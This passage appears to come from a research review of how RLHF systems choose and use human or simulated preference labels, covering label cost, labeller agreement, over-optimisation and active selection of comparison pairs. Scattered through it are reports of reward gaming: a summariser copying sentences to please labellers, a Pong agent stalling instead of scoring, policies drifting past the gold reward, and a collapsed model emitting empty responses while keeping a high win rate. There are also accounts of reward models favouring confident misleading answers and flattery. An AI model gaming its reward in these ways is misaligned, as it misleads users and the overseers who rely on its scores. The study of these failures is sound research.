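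With 700 human comparisons per robot, the agents usually did nearly as well as with 700 from a program that used the true reward. A human label was between 50% and 100% as useful as one from the program, depending on the task. On Ant, a walking robot, agents did better with human labels because the instructions told people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, which happened to guide learning well. On most Atari games, 5,500 human comparisons worked as well as 5,500 from the program or slightly worse, and often about as well as 3,300 from the program. Christiano and colleagues suggest that mistakes, inconsistency between contractors and an uneven labelling pace may explain the difference. Each result with human labels comes from a single training run, so some of the differences between tasks could be luck. Still, experiments with a simulated labeller can clearly underestimate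 how many labels people would need to provide.

The same method worked on tasks with no built-in reward. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which the researchers made themselves in less than an hour.

Ziegler and colleagues moved to text, asking labellers to pick the best of four outputs. For the style tasks, labellers chose the most positive or the most vividly descriptive continuation of a passage from a book. Labellers preferred the policies trained on 5,000 choices to the original model on 88% of passages for positivity and 86% for description. Policies trained on 20,000 choices were no better.

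Summarising was harder. After 60,000 choices by labellers, the policy had become what Ziegler and colleagues call a "smart copier". It copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles, though it skipped greetings and other preamble. Labellers preferred its Reddit summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time, but they slightly preferred the first three sentences of the post to its summaries. Their instructions told them to penalise inaccuracy but didn't mention copying. Copied sentences are nearly always accurate and easy to spot, so labellers could work quickly by treating copying as a sign of accuracy. The reward model learned the standard the labellers applied instead of the one the researchers intended.

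### Labelling the current policy's output

Ziegler and colleagues trained a second summarising policy offline, with the same number of labels. On Reddit posts, labellers preferred the online policy 71% of the time according to the paper's introduction, or 64% according to its results table. The experiments were noisy, though. The policy trained on 60,000 labels beat the one trained on 30,000 only 40% of the time.

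Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, ran a cleaner test at Anthropic. Their crowdworkers held open-ended conversations with a model and chose between two responses at each turn. For about five weeks, the researchers retrained the reward model and the policy roughly weekly and had the crowdworkers talk to the new policies. They then trained two policies on about 44,000 comparisons each, one using only comparisons from the initial model and the other using an even mixture of comparisons from the initial model, from best-of-n ranking (usually with 16 responses) and from the weekly policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture.

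The number of labels was the same, so the gain came from which responses people had judged. The researchers changed the source of the candidates and did not pick informative pairs from a pool, so the gain isn't evidence for a selection rule. The weekly updates also can't account for all of the gain, since a third of the mixture came from best-of-n ranking. Bai and colleagues add that their crowdworkers probably improved during the project, which would favour the later data.

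Better policies also made labelling harder. The final reward model predicted 74% of labellers' choices between the initial model's responses, 70% after best-of-n ranking and 67% for the weekly policies. A developer who keeps collecting labels as the policy improves should expect later labels to be less predictable.

### Ratings, demonstrations and other feedback

Christiano and colleagues preferred comparisons to scores because people found it much easier to compare clips consistently than to score them consistently. They tested how well a reward model learned from each kind of label, but they generated the labels from the true reward. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, probably because the size of the rewards varied so widely, and neither kind of label was consistently better on Atari. These results support training reward models on comparisons, but they are little evidence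 about how consistently people label.

Ziegler and colleagues tried having people rate outputs from 1 to 10 but ran into practical problems. Two good labellers often used the scale differently, so their scores needed adjusting before being combined. If most scores were 7s and 8s, a careless labeller could pass quality checks by giving only those scores. Scores also drifted during training as labellers got used to better outputs. Comparisons avoid this drift because labellers judge outputs against each other rather than against an absolute standard.

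In machine translation experiments, by contrast, *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (2018) found five-point ratings about as reliable as pairwise preferences, and easier for a reward model to learn from. *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020) gives figures for what appears to be the same experiment. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when raters agree perfectly, was 0.51 for ratings and 0.39 for pairwise judgements. Both figures were calculated after removing inconsistent raters from the ratings data and the most disputed outputs from the pairwise data.

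Recent studies have also measured speed. In *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (2025), three groups of five professional annotators judged responses side by side. Those who made a plain two-way choice took 45 seconds per example, and those who used a five-point scale took 53. The five-point group was more consistent, both with one another and with their own answers a week later. The third group used the paper's own format, which lets annotators record hesitation, and was the fastest, at 38 seconds, and the most consistent. These differences are only suggestive, because the groups were small and the researchers were promoting their own format. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025) estimates that ranking two translations side by side costs about a third less than the standard method of marking and classifying the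 errors in each one.

The evidence favours comparisons mainly because they are quick and don't drift. It doesn't support the common claim that people are always more consistent when they compare. A graded preference may carry more information, and some projects already collect one. Bai and colleagues let crowdworkers show how strongly they preferred a response, then dropped the weakest preferences and treated the rest as equally strong.

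Evidence against demonstrations is hard to interpret. Stiennon and colleagues trained a summarising model with 1.3 billion parameters on comparisons, and it beat the summaries Reddit users had written for their own posts 61% of the time. A model ten times larger, trained only to imitate those users' summaries, beat them 43% of the time. The researchers could not afford to have trained labellers spend as much time writing good summaries as they spent on comparisons, so nobody knows how well imitating those would have worked.

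The InstructGPT experiments also leave open whether an hour spent comparing outputs improves a model more than an hour spent writing demonstrations. Ouyang and colleagues found that labellers preferred policies trained with PPO to models trained only on demonstrations. But the PPO policies had learned from both demonstrations and rankings, so the result shows that comparisons add something to demonstrations.

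Training on demonstrations can improve a model only so far. Bai and colleagues hired professional writers to play the assistant, and crowdworkers preferred the model's responses to the writers' about 57% of the time. The researchers caution that the test may not represent real tasks. If the result does apply to such tasks, imitating those writers would not have improved the model much.

Robotics researchers have found that people who demonstrate a task attend to some aspects of it and neglect others. In an example from *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), someone teaching a robot to carry coffee keeps it away from a laptop but pays little attention to how close it gets to a person. The demonstrations then mislead the robot about that distance. Comparisons can fill in what the demonstrations missed, which is a better reason to use both than any general ranking of the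 two.

### How often people agree

Agreement rates are comparable only after allowing for chance. Two people who choose at random agree 50% of the time when choosing between two options and 25% of the time when choosing among four. The last column below therefore shows how far each rate lies between chance and full agreement, calculated as $(a-c)/(1-c)$, where $a$ is the observed agreement and $c$ is the chance level.

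| Study and task | Who agreed | Agreement | Chance | Chance-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues: most positive of four continuations | Two labellers | 38% | 25% | 17% |
| Same task | Two researchers | 62% | 25% | 49% |
| Ziegler and colleagues: best of four Reddit summaries | Two labellers | 46% | 25% | 28% |
| Same task | Two researchers | 61% | 25% | 48% |
| Stiennon and colleagues: better of two Reddit summaries | Two labellers | 72% | 50% | 44% |
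| Same task, summaries from one model | Labeller and researcher | 77% | 50% | 54% |
| Same task, summaries from one model | Two researchers | 73% | 50% | 46% |
| Ouyang and colleagues: responses to varied requests | Two labellers who supplied training data | 73% | 50% | 45% |
| Same task | Two labellers who did not | 77% | 50% | 55% |
| Bai and colleagues: more helpful or more harmful chat response | Researcher and crowdworker | 63% | 50% | 26% |

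On this scale, the researchers who agreed on 61% of four-way choices scored slightly higher than labellers who agreed on 72% of two-way choices. Training the labellers also seems to matter. Stiennon and colleagues wrote detailed instructions, gave labellers regular feedback and answered their questions in a chat room, whereas Bai and colleagues mostly let crowdworkers decide what "helpful" meant.

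Careful labellers can still have a low rate of agreement, because some pairs are much closer in quality than others. In Stiennon and colleagues' project, agreement between labellers and researchers ranged from about 65%, when the least proficient labellers compared two summaries from the same policy, to about 85%, when the most proficient compared a model's summary with a human one. Researchers who discussed their choices with one another reached about 95% agreement, which suggests that many disagreements arose because one person had noticed something the other had missed.

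### A second label or a new pair

A developer with a fixed budget can ask several people about the same pair or ask one person about each of several pairs. The agreement rate alone doesn't settle which is better. Suppose that in every pair, 83% of labellers prefer the same response. Two labellers then agree $0.83^2 + 0.17^2$, or 72%, of the time, and a majority vote of three picks the more popular response 92% of the time. Now suppose instead that labellers are unanimous on 44% of the pairs and evenly split on the rest. Two labellers again agree 72% of the time, but voting doesn't help, because one label is enough for a unanimous pair and neither response is more popular in the others.

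Stiennon and colleagues' data are closer to the case in which voting works. Using the most common of three labels instead of a single label raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. If the researchers chose in the same way as the labellers, agreement would rise to 78% in the 83% case and stay at 72% in the coin-toss case.

Even so, voting is an inefficient way to collect training labels. As a rough rule, the value of a noisy two-way label is proportional to $(2a-1)^2$, where $a$ is how often it matches an independent judge. That gives 0.19 for a single label with 72% agreement and 0.29 for a vote with 77%, so the vote is about 1.5 times as valuable but takes three times the work. Labelling three new pairs instead would also cover more kinds of response. Stiennon and colleagues usually collected one label per pair so that they could label as many pairs as possible. They found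 that discarding less confident labels made the reward model worse, and that leaving out the workers who agreed least didn't help.

Having more than one person label some of the same pairs is still necessary for checking quality. Stiennon and colleagues drew 10% to 20% of each labeller's questions from a shared pool, and Ziegler and colleagues sent 5% of their questions to five people. Repeated labels also show whether people disagree about a particular pair.

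Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, used such repeats to test which pairs make the best training data. In Stiennon and colleagues' dataset, labellers split 11 to 11 on one pair and agreed 22 to 0 on another. Gooding and Mansoor built four training sets of 2,000 comparisons each from this dataset: the pairs with the most agreement, the pairs with the least, a set matching the full dataset's spread of agreement, and a random sample. The reward model trained on the set matching the full spread predicted new choices best, and the one trained on the pairs with the least agreement was clearly the worst.

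This result counts against labelling pairs whose predicted outcome is near 50%, since labellers will disagree about many of them. The advantage of the full spread over the random sample is less certain. Training on the full spread produced scores that matched expert ratings of news summaries better on coherence and relevance, but training on the random sample did better on fluency and factual consistency.

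In Stiennon and colleagues' experiments, each doubling of the data between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by only about 1.1 percentage points. Doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8 points.

Adding new labellers also widens the data. Ouyang and colleagues split their labellers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models correctly predicted 72.4% of choices by the labellers they were trained on and 69.6% of choices by the group left out. Most of what the models learned therefore carried over to other people, though all the labellers came from a team of about 40 contractors whom OpenAI had screened.

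### Labeller biases

Errors that labellers share don't cancel out in a vote, and a reward model can exaggerate them. Length is the best-measured case. Stiennon and colleagues estimate that longer summaries explain about a third of their larger policy's advantage over imitation alone. Their reward model also showed a stronger bias towards length than people did in a test where labellers made small edits to improve summaries. When an edit made the summary shorter, other people still preferred the edited version 76% of the time, but the reward model preferred it only 63%.

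Labellers also reward things they don't check. Bai and colleagues told crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful, yet the crowdworkers often preferred responses with broken web links. Similarly, in the few test cases where the resulting reward model was confidently wrong, it preferred a thorough-sounding but misleading answer to an honest admission of ignorance. One such answer was a polished explanation of US presidential elections that gave the wrong number of electors.

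Labellers may also favour responses that agree with them. This is a clear risk in Bai and colleagues' set-up, where labellers chose between responses to messages they had written themselves and so could reward answers that flattered their own opinions. Their comparisons don't separate a preference for flattery from a preference for helpfulness. Ouyang and colleagues mostly used customers' requests, which gives labellers less incentive to reward flattery but means they have to guess what the customer wanted.

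Active selection could reduce shared biases or strengthen them. A selection rule might pair a short, correct answer with a long, wrong one, and a reward model needs such pairs to learn to separate length from quality. But if labellers don't check the facts, they will choose the long answer, and the label will strengthen the model's bias on a pair where a correct label would have done the most to reduce it.

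### What labels cost

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons cost about $36, the price of five hours of labelling at the US minimum wage. Computing for the same training run cost about $25, so they expected little benefit from reducing the number of labels further.

Text takes much longer to judge. Stiennon and colleagues' training set of about 65,000 comparisons took thousands of hours to label, and each thousand hours works out to 55 seconds per comparison. The 2025 annotation study measured 45 seconds per comparison, which is more than 12 hours for 1,000 comparisons. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) puts human evaluation at $1,000 or more per 1,000 items and an AI judge at $10 to $50. These prices are rough ranges drawn from earlier work, and specialist labelling can cost far more.

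The labels in the final dataset are only part of the cost of data collection. Ziegler and colleagues' supplier tested its workers on questions with known answers and discarded data from those who did badly. For a short training run, this overhead could easily exceed the cost of the labels. Online collection added to the overhead, because the reward model had already trained on some of a poor worker's labels by the time the supplier identified that worker. The researchers recommended collecting labels in batches instead, and noted that batches would also suit active learning.

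At a dollar per label, halving a dataset of 65,000 comparisons would save about $32,000, which is worthwhile if the selection system is cheap to build and run. But replacing people with an AI judge would save 95% or more of the labelling cost, so active selection is most valuable where developers need human judgement.

### People answering actively chosen questions

The direct way to test a selection rule is to have the same people answer some questions chosen by the rule and some chosen at random, then compare what the system learns from each set. *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021) reports such a test in robotics. Eighteen people taught a robot how to serve a drink, with preferences about five factors, including the choice of drink, the speed and the height of the path. They watched pairs of movements and used a slider to show which they preferred and by how much. Each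 person answered ten questions chosen for expected information gain and ten chosen at random.

The actively chosen questions produced a reward model that better predicted the same person's answers to new questions ($p < 0.001$). Participants also watched the best movement according to each learned reward. They were about twice as likely to rate the movement from the actively chosen questions higher, although this result was borderline ($p \approx 0.05$).

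This is evidence that active selection can work with people, but the setting was very favourable. The robot had only 120 possible movements to choose from, the researchers knew which factors mattered, and each reward model had to fit only one person. The researchers also compared active with random questions only when participants answered with the slider. Participants gave ordinary choices too, including an option for "about equal", but the researchers used these only to compare that format with the slider.

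Other robotics studies asked people actively chosen questions but did not include randomly chosen ones as a control. In *Asking Easy Questions* (2019), each participant answered 15 questions chosen for information gain and 15 chosen by volume removal, which tries to eliminate as many candidate reward functions as possible with each answer. People found the information-gain questions easier, partly because volume removal kept showing them pairs they couldn't tell apart. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) compared the same two rules with people. *Here's What I've Learned* (2021) used information gain as its baseline and tested questions that also show the person what the robot has learned so far.

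In the most recent study, by Merker and colleagues (October 2026), a robot works out which aspects of a task the demonstrations neglected, asks about those, and tells the person what to focus on. In their user study, the better-targeted questions and the explanations each improved the learned reward significantly, and the two worked better together. They used random questions as a baseline only in simulations. Experiments with simulated labellers could easily miss the gain from explanations, because a person's answer depends on what they happen to notice as well as on which pair they see.

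None of these five studies used people's answers to train a language model. Christiano and colleagues also had contractors answer questions selected by an ensemble, but they compared this method with random selection only on simulated labels. The human-label experiments by Ziegler, Stiennon, Ouyang, Bai and their colleagues did not compare actively selected pairs of texts with random ones. Gooding and Mansoor came closer, using human labels to compare selected pairs of summaries with a random sample. But they selected pairs by how much labellers had agreed, which a developer can know only after paying for the labels.

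The robotics result may not carry over to text, because the rule for selecting pairs changes the labellers' work as well as the data. If the rule favours close calls between long answers, each label may take longer and be less reliable than a label on a random pair. Christiano and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they varied clip length. The reward model learned more per comparison from longer clips, but less per frame. A fair test would therefore count hours of human work as well as labels.

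The experiment would also have to be large. Based on Stiennon and colleagues' figures, a method that halved the number of labels needed would raise accuracy by about 1.1 points with the same number of labels. Measuring a reward model's accuracy with a standard error of half a point takes about 8,400 test comparisons if the accuracy is near 70%. Testing both reward models on the same pairs would reduce that number, but people would still have to label the test pairs and two separate training sets.

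## Experiments on choosing comparisons while the model trains

Researchers can run much larger experiments if a program labels the comparisons. They can label hundreds of thousands of pairs, repeat a training run with a different selection rule, and score every policy by the standard that produced the labels. In most of the experiments below, the policy changes while the labels come in. Researchers can then reduce the number of labels they need by comparing the current policy's responses instead of old ones, and by choosing the most informative pair among them. Some experiments change both at once, which makes it hard to tell how much each contributes.

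### Why old labels lose value

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when a policy keeps optimising against a fixed reward model. They replaced human labellers with the six-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, which they called the gold model. It labelled 100,000 pairs, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its choices. They could then use the gold model to score the output of policies optimised against the smaller models.

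As optimisation continued, the smaller models' scores kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. This is over-optimisation. Two formulas fit the gold score well, one for best-of-n ranking and one for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and its starting point, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants that differ between the two formulas. For example, if $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the gold score in best-of-n ranking peaks at $d = 2.5$, which means choosing the best of about 1,400 responses. Choosing from more than that lowers the gold score. More labels and larger reward models both raised the gold score. A KL penalty worked much like stopping early. It kept the policy near its starting point but did not improve the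 gold score at any given distance, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings. Too much optimization can also lower the gold score when there is no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's judgments as the gold standard.

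Gao and colleagues distinguish two main causes. The first is that the reward model makes random errors, so the policy favours some responses only because they are overrated. This reduces the gain from the start, but under simple assumptions it would not make the gold score fall. They attribute the fall mostly to the second cause, which is that the policy produces responses unlike any in the labelled data. For example, if longer answers were usually better among the labelled responses, the reward model may learn to prefer length, and the policy may then produce answers far longer than any the labeller saw. The old labels are still correct, but they are comparisons between responses that the policy no longer gives.

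Fresh labels address the second cause. Suppose developers split a total distance $d$ into $k$ equal rounds and fit a new reward model to new labels in each. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same throughout, the final gold score is

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d + \beta \log k)$$

This is $k$ times the gain from a single round over the distance $d/k$, so under the formula, every round gains as much as the first. Gao and colleagues say that the formula can hold only up to some number of rounds. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) simulated repeated rounds and found that over-optimisation shrank, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds.

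A recent result describes the returns from continuing to label a fixed policy's output. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model the true rewards of possible responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. They prove that $M$ comparisons can raise the average reward by at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

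where $K$ is the KL divergence allowed and $p$ is the chance that a given response is relevant to a given prompt. The second term has a simple explanation. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ are relevant, so even a perfect learner can do no better than pick the best of those. The best of many normal draws improves very slowly as the number of draws grows. The best of a million is only about 1.5 times as far above the average as the best of a thousand.

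They tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the labeller and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The largest gain from best-of-n ranking grew in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$. For their smallest reward model, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99% of the variation, while $\sqrt{M}$ explained 80%. Plain $\log M$ fitted about equally well for that model, and slightly better with noisy labels, but returns diminish quickly in either case.

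The proof assumes that the pairs are fixed without knowledge of the rewards, and Aouad and colleagues leave adaptive collection to future work. Still, their model suggests why labelling the current policy's output could help. If training has raised the average reward by three standard deviations, the old policy would produce a response at least as good as a typical new one only about once in 740 attempts. A dataset drawn from the old policy would therefore contain few pairs in which both responses are that good, and the current policy needs those comparisons to improve further.

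### Mixed results on robots and games

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues tested online collection and selection separately. They removed one component at a time from their full system and trained on simulated labels.

Collecting all the labels at the start of training worked badly. In Pong, it sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but never tried to score, so the same rally could go on indefinitely. The reward model had learned only part of the true reward, and training optimized the policy heavily for that part. Christiano and colleagues concluded that labelling has to continue while the agent learns.

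The results for selecting pairs were much less convincing. Their system drew ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed and kept those on which three reward models disagreed most. On some tasks this did worse than choosing pairs at random. They called the rule a crude approximation and suggested estimating the value of each answer instead. Three models are very few for measuring disagreement. If the predictions for a pair follow a normal distribution, the standard error of a variance estimated from three models is as large as the variance itself, while with 100 models it is about 14% of the variance. Keeping the tenth of pairs with the highest estimates therefore partly selects for noise.

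*Active Reward Modelling for Agent Alignment* (Clarke, 2019), an Oxford master's dissertation, tested seven possible explanations for the mixed results. The first experiments used CartPole, a simple task in which an agent keeps a pole upright on a moving cart. Refitting the reward model from scratch after each batch of labels helped both random and active selection. Choosing one pair at a time instead of ten improved selection by information gain, probably because the best ten pairs repeat much of the same information. (By Clarke's account, Christiano and colleagues chose up to 500 at once.) With both changes, Clarke compared four selection rules and two ways of estimating uncertainty, and none clearly beat random selection.

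To test whether the uncertainty estimates were broken, Clarke then added 50 copies of one pair to a pool of 50 pairs. Random selection wasted labels on the copies and did much worse. Selection by information gain did about as well as before, so the estimates were good enough to steer selection away from a pair the labeller had already compared. But CartPole needed only about 30 labels, which may be too few for the estimates to become useful for subtler distinctions.

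A single run in a small grid, where the agent had to reach a goal, gave a similar result. About 17% of clips from a randomly moving agent showed it reaching the goal, so random pairs were often informative. Clarke then added a square of lava next to the goal, after which about 95% of clips showed neither success nor failure and only 1% showed success. With the lava, active selection by information gain or disagreement needed fewer labels than random selection, averaged over three runs. A third selection rule did clearly worse than disagreement.

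Clarke concludes that active selection helps when a task needs many labels and informative clips are uncommon but still frequent enough to appear among the candidates. If the agent almost never does anything informative, no selection rule can find a useful pair. The experiments used toy tasks and few runs, but these conditions make sense for language models too. For example, if all sixteen responses to a prompt contain the same mistake, comparing any two of them won't reveal it. Clarke also notes that a follow-up project in 2018 left out active selection.

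### Cheaper uncertainty estimates

Refitting several networks after every label would be far too slow for a large model. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, keep a single network and describe the uncertainty about its parameters in 200 dimensions. They first train the network on a small set of labels, record how its parameters move, and find 200 directions that capture most of the movement. They then keep a normal distribution over positions along those directions and update it after each new label with an extended Kalman filter, a method engineers use to track moving objects from noisy measurements. Drawing 100 positions from the distribution gives 100 versions of the reward model without training 100 networks.

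The update uses only the newest label, whereas the other methods retrained on all the labels collected so far. On 12 simulated control tasks, it was about five times faster than an ensemble of five networks and predicted the labeller's choices at least as well.

Zhou and Biyik tested three selection rules (information gain, disagreement and entropy), each with five ways of estimating uncertainty. Only information gain did at least as well as random selection with all five. A poor rule can therefore cancel out the benefit of a reasonable uncertainty estimate.

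Zhou and Biyik's experiments don't show what happens as a policy changes, because the candidate pairs came from fixed recordings and the policies were trained afterwards. Each reward model was also tiny compared with language models and learned from 60 labels, which were nearly always simulated. All the active methods led to policies of similar quality, even though some produced more accurate reward models. Zhou and Biyik say it is unclear whether the method would work for reward models built on large language models.

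### Efficient exploration with a language model

The largest reported saving for a language model comes from Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind. Their policy is a version of Gemma with nine billion parameters, already fine-tuned on demonstrations. Training goes through 200,000 prompts in batches of 64, and each batch has four steps:

1. The current policy generates sixteen responses to each prompt, choosing each token at random from the five most probable so that the responses vary.
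2. For every possible pair, the 100 ensemble members predict the chance that the labeller will prefer the first response. The system sends the pair with the greatest variance in these predictions to the simulated labeller, so each prompt receives one label.
3. The system updates the main reward model on the 64 new choices. It then updates the ensemble members with the shared network frozen.
4. The system updates the policy with the main reward model's predictions. It uses the labelled pair and the highest- and lowest-scoring of the sixteen responses, then generates responses to 64 more prompts and uses the two best and two worst for each.

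The last step needs no further labels. A label improves the reward model, and the reward model then scores many pairs that the labeller never saw. If $p$ is the predicted chance that response $y$ beats the other response in its pair, the policy update is

$$\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2} + \epsilon\right)\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

together with a penalty for moving away from a running average of recent policies. The gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the direction in which the parameters must change to make $y$ more probable. Without the small positive number $\epsilon$, a response with a 73% chance of winning gets a push of 0.23 and its rival gets −0.23. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, to take an illustrative value, the pushes are 0.24 and −0.22.

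This small term prevents the collapse seen in earlier online methods, where performance improved for a while and then fell sharply. Lowering the learning rate or returning to an earlier version of the policy limited the damage, but the final policies were still worse than those trained with the extra term. Asghari and colleagues demonstrate the effect without explaining it. One plausible reason is that making a response less probable does not control where the probability goes, and some may shift to incoherent text. A slight bias towards whatever the policy has just generated would counteract that drift.

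They measured performance on 1,000 new prompts as the average probability that the simulated labeller would prefer the trained policy's response to the original model's. With fewer than 20,000 labels, the full method matched an offline policy trained on 200,000. They say earlier work on active selection for language models reported needing two to five times fewer labels, on narrower ranges of prompts.

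### How much comes from selection

The tenfold saving combines online collection with selection. To separate them, Asghari and colleagues trained four versions:

| Version | Source of the labelled responses | Choice of pair | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | The original policy | Random | Once, after all labels are in |
| Periodic | The policy from the previous round | Random | New models every 25,600 labels |
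| Online | The current policy | Random | After every 64 labels |
| Information-directed | The current policy | Greatest variance | After every 64 labels |

The periodic version did better than the offline version. The two differ only in how recent the responses are, so this comparison isolates the value of fresh labels. The online version also did better than the offline version, but it added the small positive term and trained the policy on the responses the reward model scored best and worst, so its advantage can't all be attributed to fresher labels.

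Comparing the online and information-directed versions gives the cleanest test of selection, because both collect labels from the current policy at the same rate and update their policies in the same way. The information-directed version has a slightly more elaborate scoring layer, but adding such a layer to the other versions didn't help them. Selecting pairs by variance gave a clear further gain. Asghari and colleagues describe the gains from online learning and exploration as both enormous, but they show the separate effects only as curves and give a number for the combined saving. It is therefore wrong to quote the tenfold saving as the benefit of active selection, because a developer could get part of it by labeling random pairs from an up-to-date policy.

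The offline version had some protection from over-optimisation, because the researchers saved a copy of its policy every 160 updates and kept the copy with the highest win rate on a separate set of test prompts. But they developed all four versions by trial and error, and they say they don't give enough detail for others to reproduce the results.

Their paper also mentions a 1,000-fold saving, which is an extrapolation. They fitted the curve

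$$w(n) = 1 - 0.5\,(n/a)^{-b}$$

to the win rates of the offline and information-directed versions, where $n$ is the number of labels and $a$ and $b$ are constants for each version. Extending both curves suggests that one million labels with the full method would match one billion offline. Nobody trained a model on a billion labels, and the offline curve extends 5,000 times beyond the data.

Small errors in the fit can greatly change an extrapolation this long. If 20,000 labels with the full method match 200,000 offline labels, and one million match one billion, then the number of offline labels needed grows roughly as the number of full-method labels raised to the power 2.2. With a power of 1.8, the reduction in labels at one million would fall from 1,000 times to about 230. The reduction could also be larger than estimated, because the very slow growth that Aouad and colleagues found would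 make offline labels even less valuable than the fitted curve implies.

The simulator that supplied the labels also judged the final policies. It judged all four versions, so the comparison fairly measures how quickly each learned the simulator's preferences. But a method that learns faster will also pick up the simulator's quirks faster, and this raises its win rate too. In one published example, the offline policy gets a simple problem about walking speed wrong and the information-directed policy gets it right, so not all the improvement is a matter of style. A second judge, or tests with known answers, would show how much of the improvement comes from better answers rather than from fitting the simulator's quirks.

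### Random pairs in online DPO

*Random Is Hard to Beat*, also published in 2026, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. The experiments used online DPO, in which each new label directly updates the policy, to train four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters. The prompts covered harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions, with 10,000 examples of each. The labels came from AI judges, including three specialised reward models and three versions of GPT-5.

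The active method first chose the prompts on which the policy had the highest entropy, estimated from the average negative log probability of its responses. Among those prompts, it then chose the response pairs with the largest gap in implicit reward. The baseline used the same number of labels but chose pairs at random from the same policy's responses. The study measured the win rate against the original fine-tuned model, as well as accuracy on seven standard tests of knowledge and reasoning to see whether training damaged the model's general ability.

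Random selection had the higher average win rate in 17 of the 27 combinations of task, model and judge. The rows below show the range of results, each averaged over three runs.

| Task and policy | Judge | Win rate, random | Win rate, active | Change in accuracy, random | Change in accuracy, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, Qwen3-1.7B | GPT-5-mini | 85.1% | 66.4% | +0.5 | +0.7 |
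| Helpfulness, Llama-3.2-3B | Skywork | 92.5% | 72.0% | −1.6 | −0.4 |
| Helpfulness, Qwen3-1.7B | Skywork | 62.3% | 64.3% | +0.6 | −0.6 |
| General instructions, Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-5 | 54.7% | 49.0% | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Harmlessness, Gemma-2B | Beaver | 54.9% | 75.9% | −9.6 | +0.1 |
| General instructions, Llama-3.2-3B | DeBERTa | 80.7% | 43.9% | +1.1 | −9.4 |

With GPT-5 judges, random selection beat active selection in all six comparisons. For the largest policy, active selection gave win rates of 49% to 52% against the original model, so by the judges' standard, training had barely improved the model. Random selection gave 53% to 58%.

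Active selection looked most useful for Gemma-2B on harmlessness. With two of the judges, random selection lowered accuracy by about 10 and 12 points on average, while active selection left it almost unchanged. Results varied widely between the random runs, and the averages suggest that some collapsed and others did not. But active selection did not reliably prevent losses. On general instructions with the DeBERTa judge, Llama-3.2-3B lost 9 points with active selection and none with random selection. Each method had only three runs, so one collapse can decide such a comparison.

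The collapses also show that a win rate can be badly misleading. In one Gemma-2B run with the Beaver judge, the average response length fell from 206 characters to zero. After 500 steps, all sixteen sampled responses were empty, yet the trained model's win rate against the original model was above 70%.

Each cycle of selecting, labelling and updating took 181 seconds with active selection, about 20 times as long as the 9 seconds with random selection. The ratio is so high partly because an AI judge answers almost at once. If people supplied the labels at 45 seconds or more per comparison, the extra computing time could be worthwhile if active selection saved many labels, but it didn't in these experiments.

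### Why the results differ

Asghari and colleagues measured their tenfold saving against offline training, while *Random Is Hard to Beat* compared active selection with random pairs from the current policy. Both headline results could hold if online collection produces a large saving and active selection adds none. But the two studies do conflict on whether selected pairs beat random ones when both come from the current policy. On this comparison, Asghari and colleagues found a clear gain and *Random Is Hard to Beat* found no consistent one.

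The selection rule is probably the most important difference. It first chooses prompts with high policy entropy, meaning that the policy could respond in many ways. A request for a poem has high entropy even if the reward of every likely poem is well known. The entropy estimate adds up over tokens, so the rule also tends to favour prompts with long answers. It then takes the pair with the largest gap in implicit reward, where the model is already most confident about the winner. If the judge agrees, the model learns little from the label. At the start of training every implicit reward is zero, so the gaps contain no information, and later they mainly reflect what the model learned from the first labels.

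Asghari and colleagues' rule selects pairs on which 100 versions of the reward model disagree, which is much closer to measuring what a label would change. Zhou and Biyik's comparison of rules supports this explanation, since most rules they tried sometimes did worse than random selection. *Random Is Hard to Beat* tested only one active rule, so its results are strong evidence against that rule in online DPO but weak evidence against selecting by disagreement.

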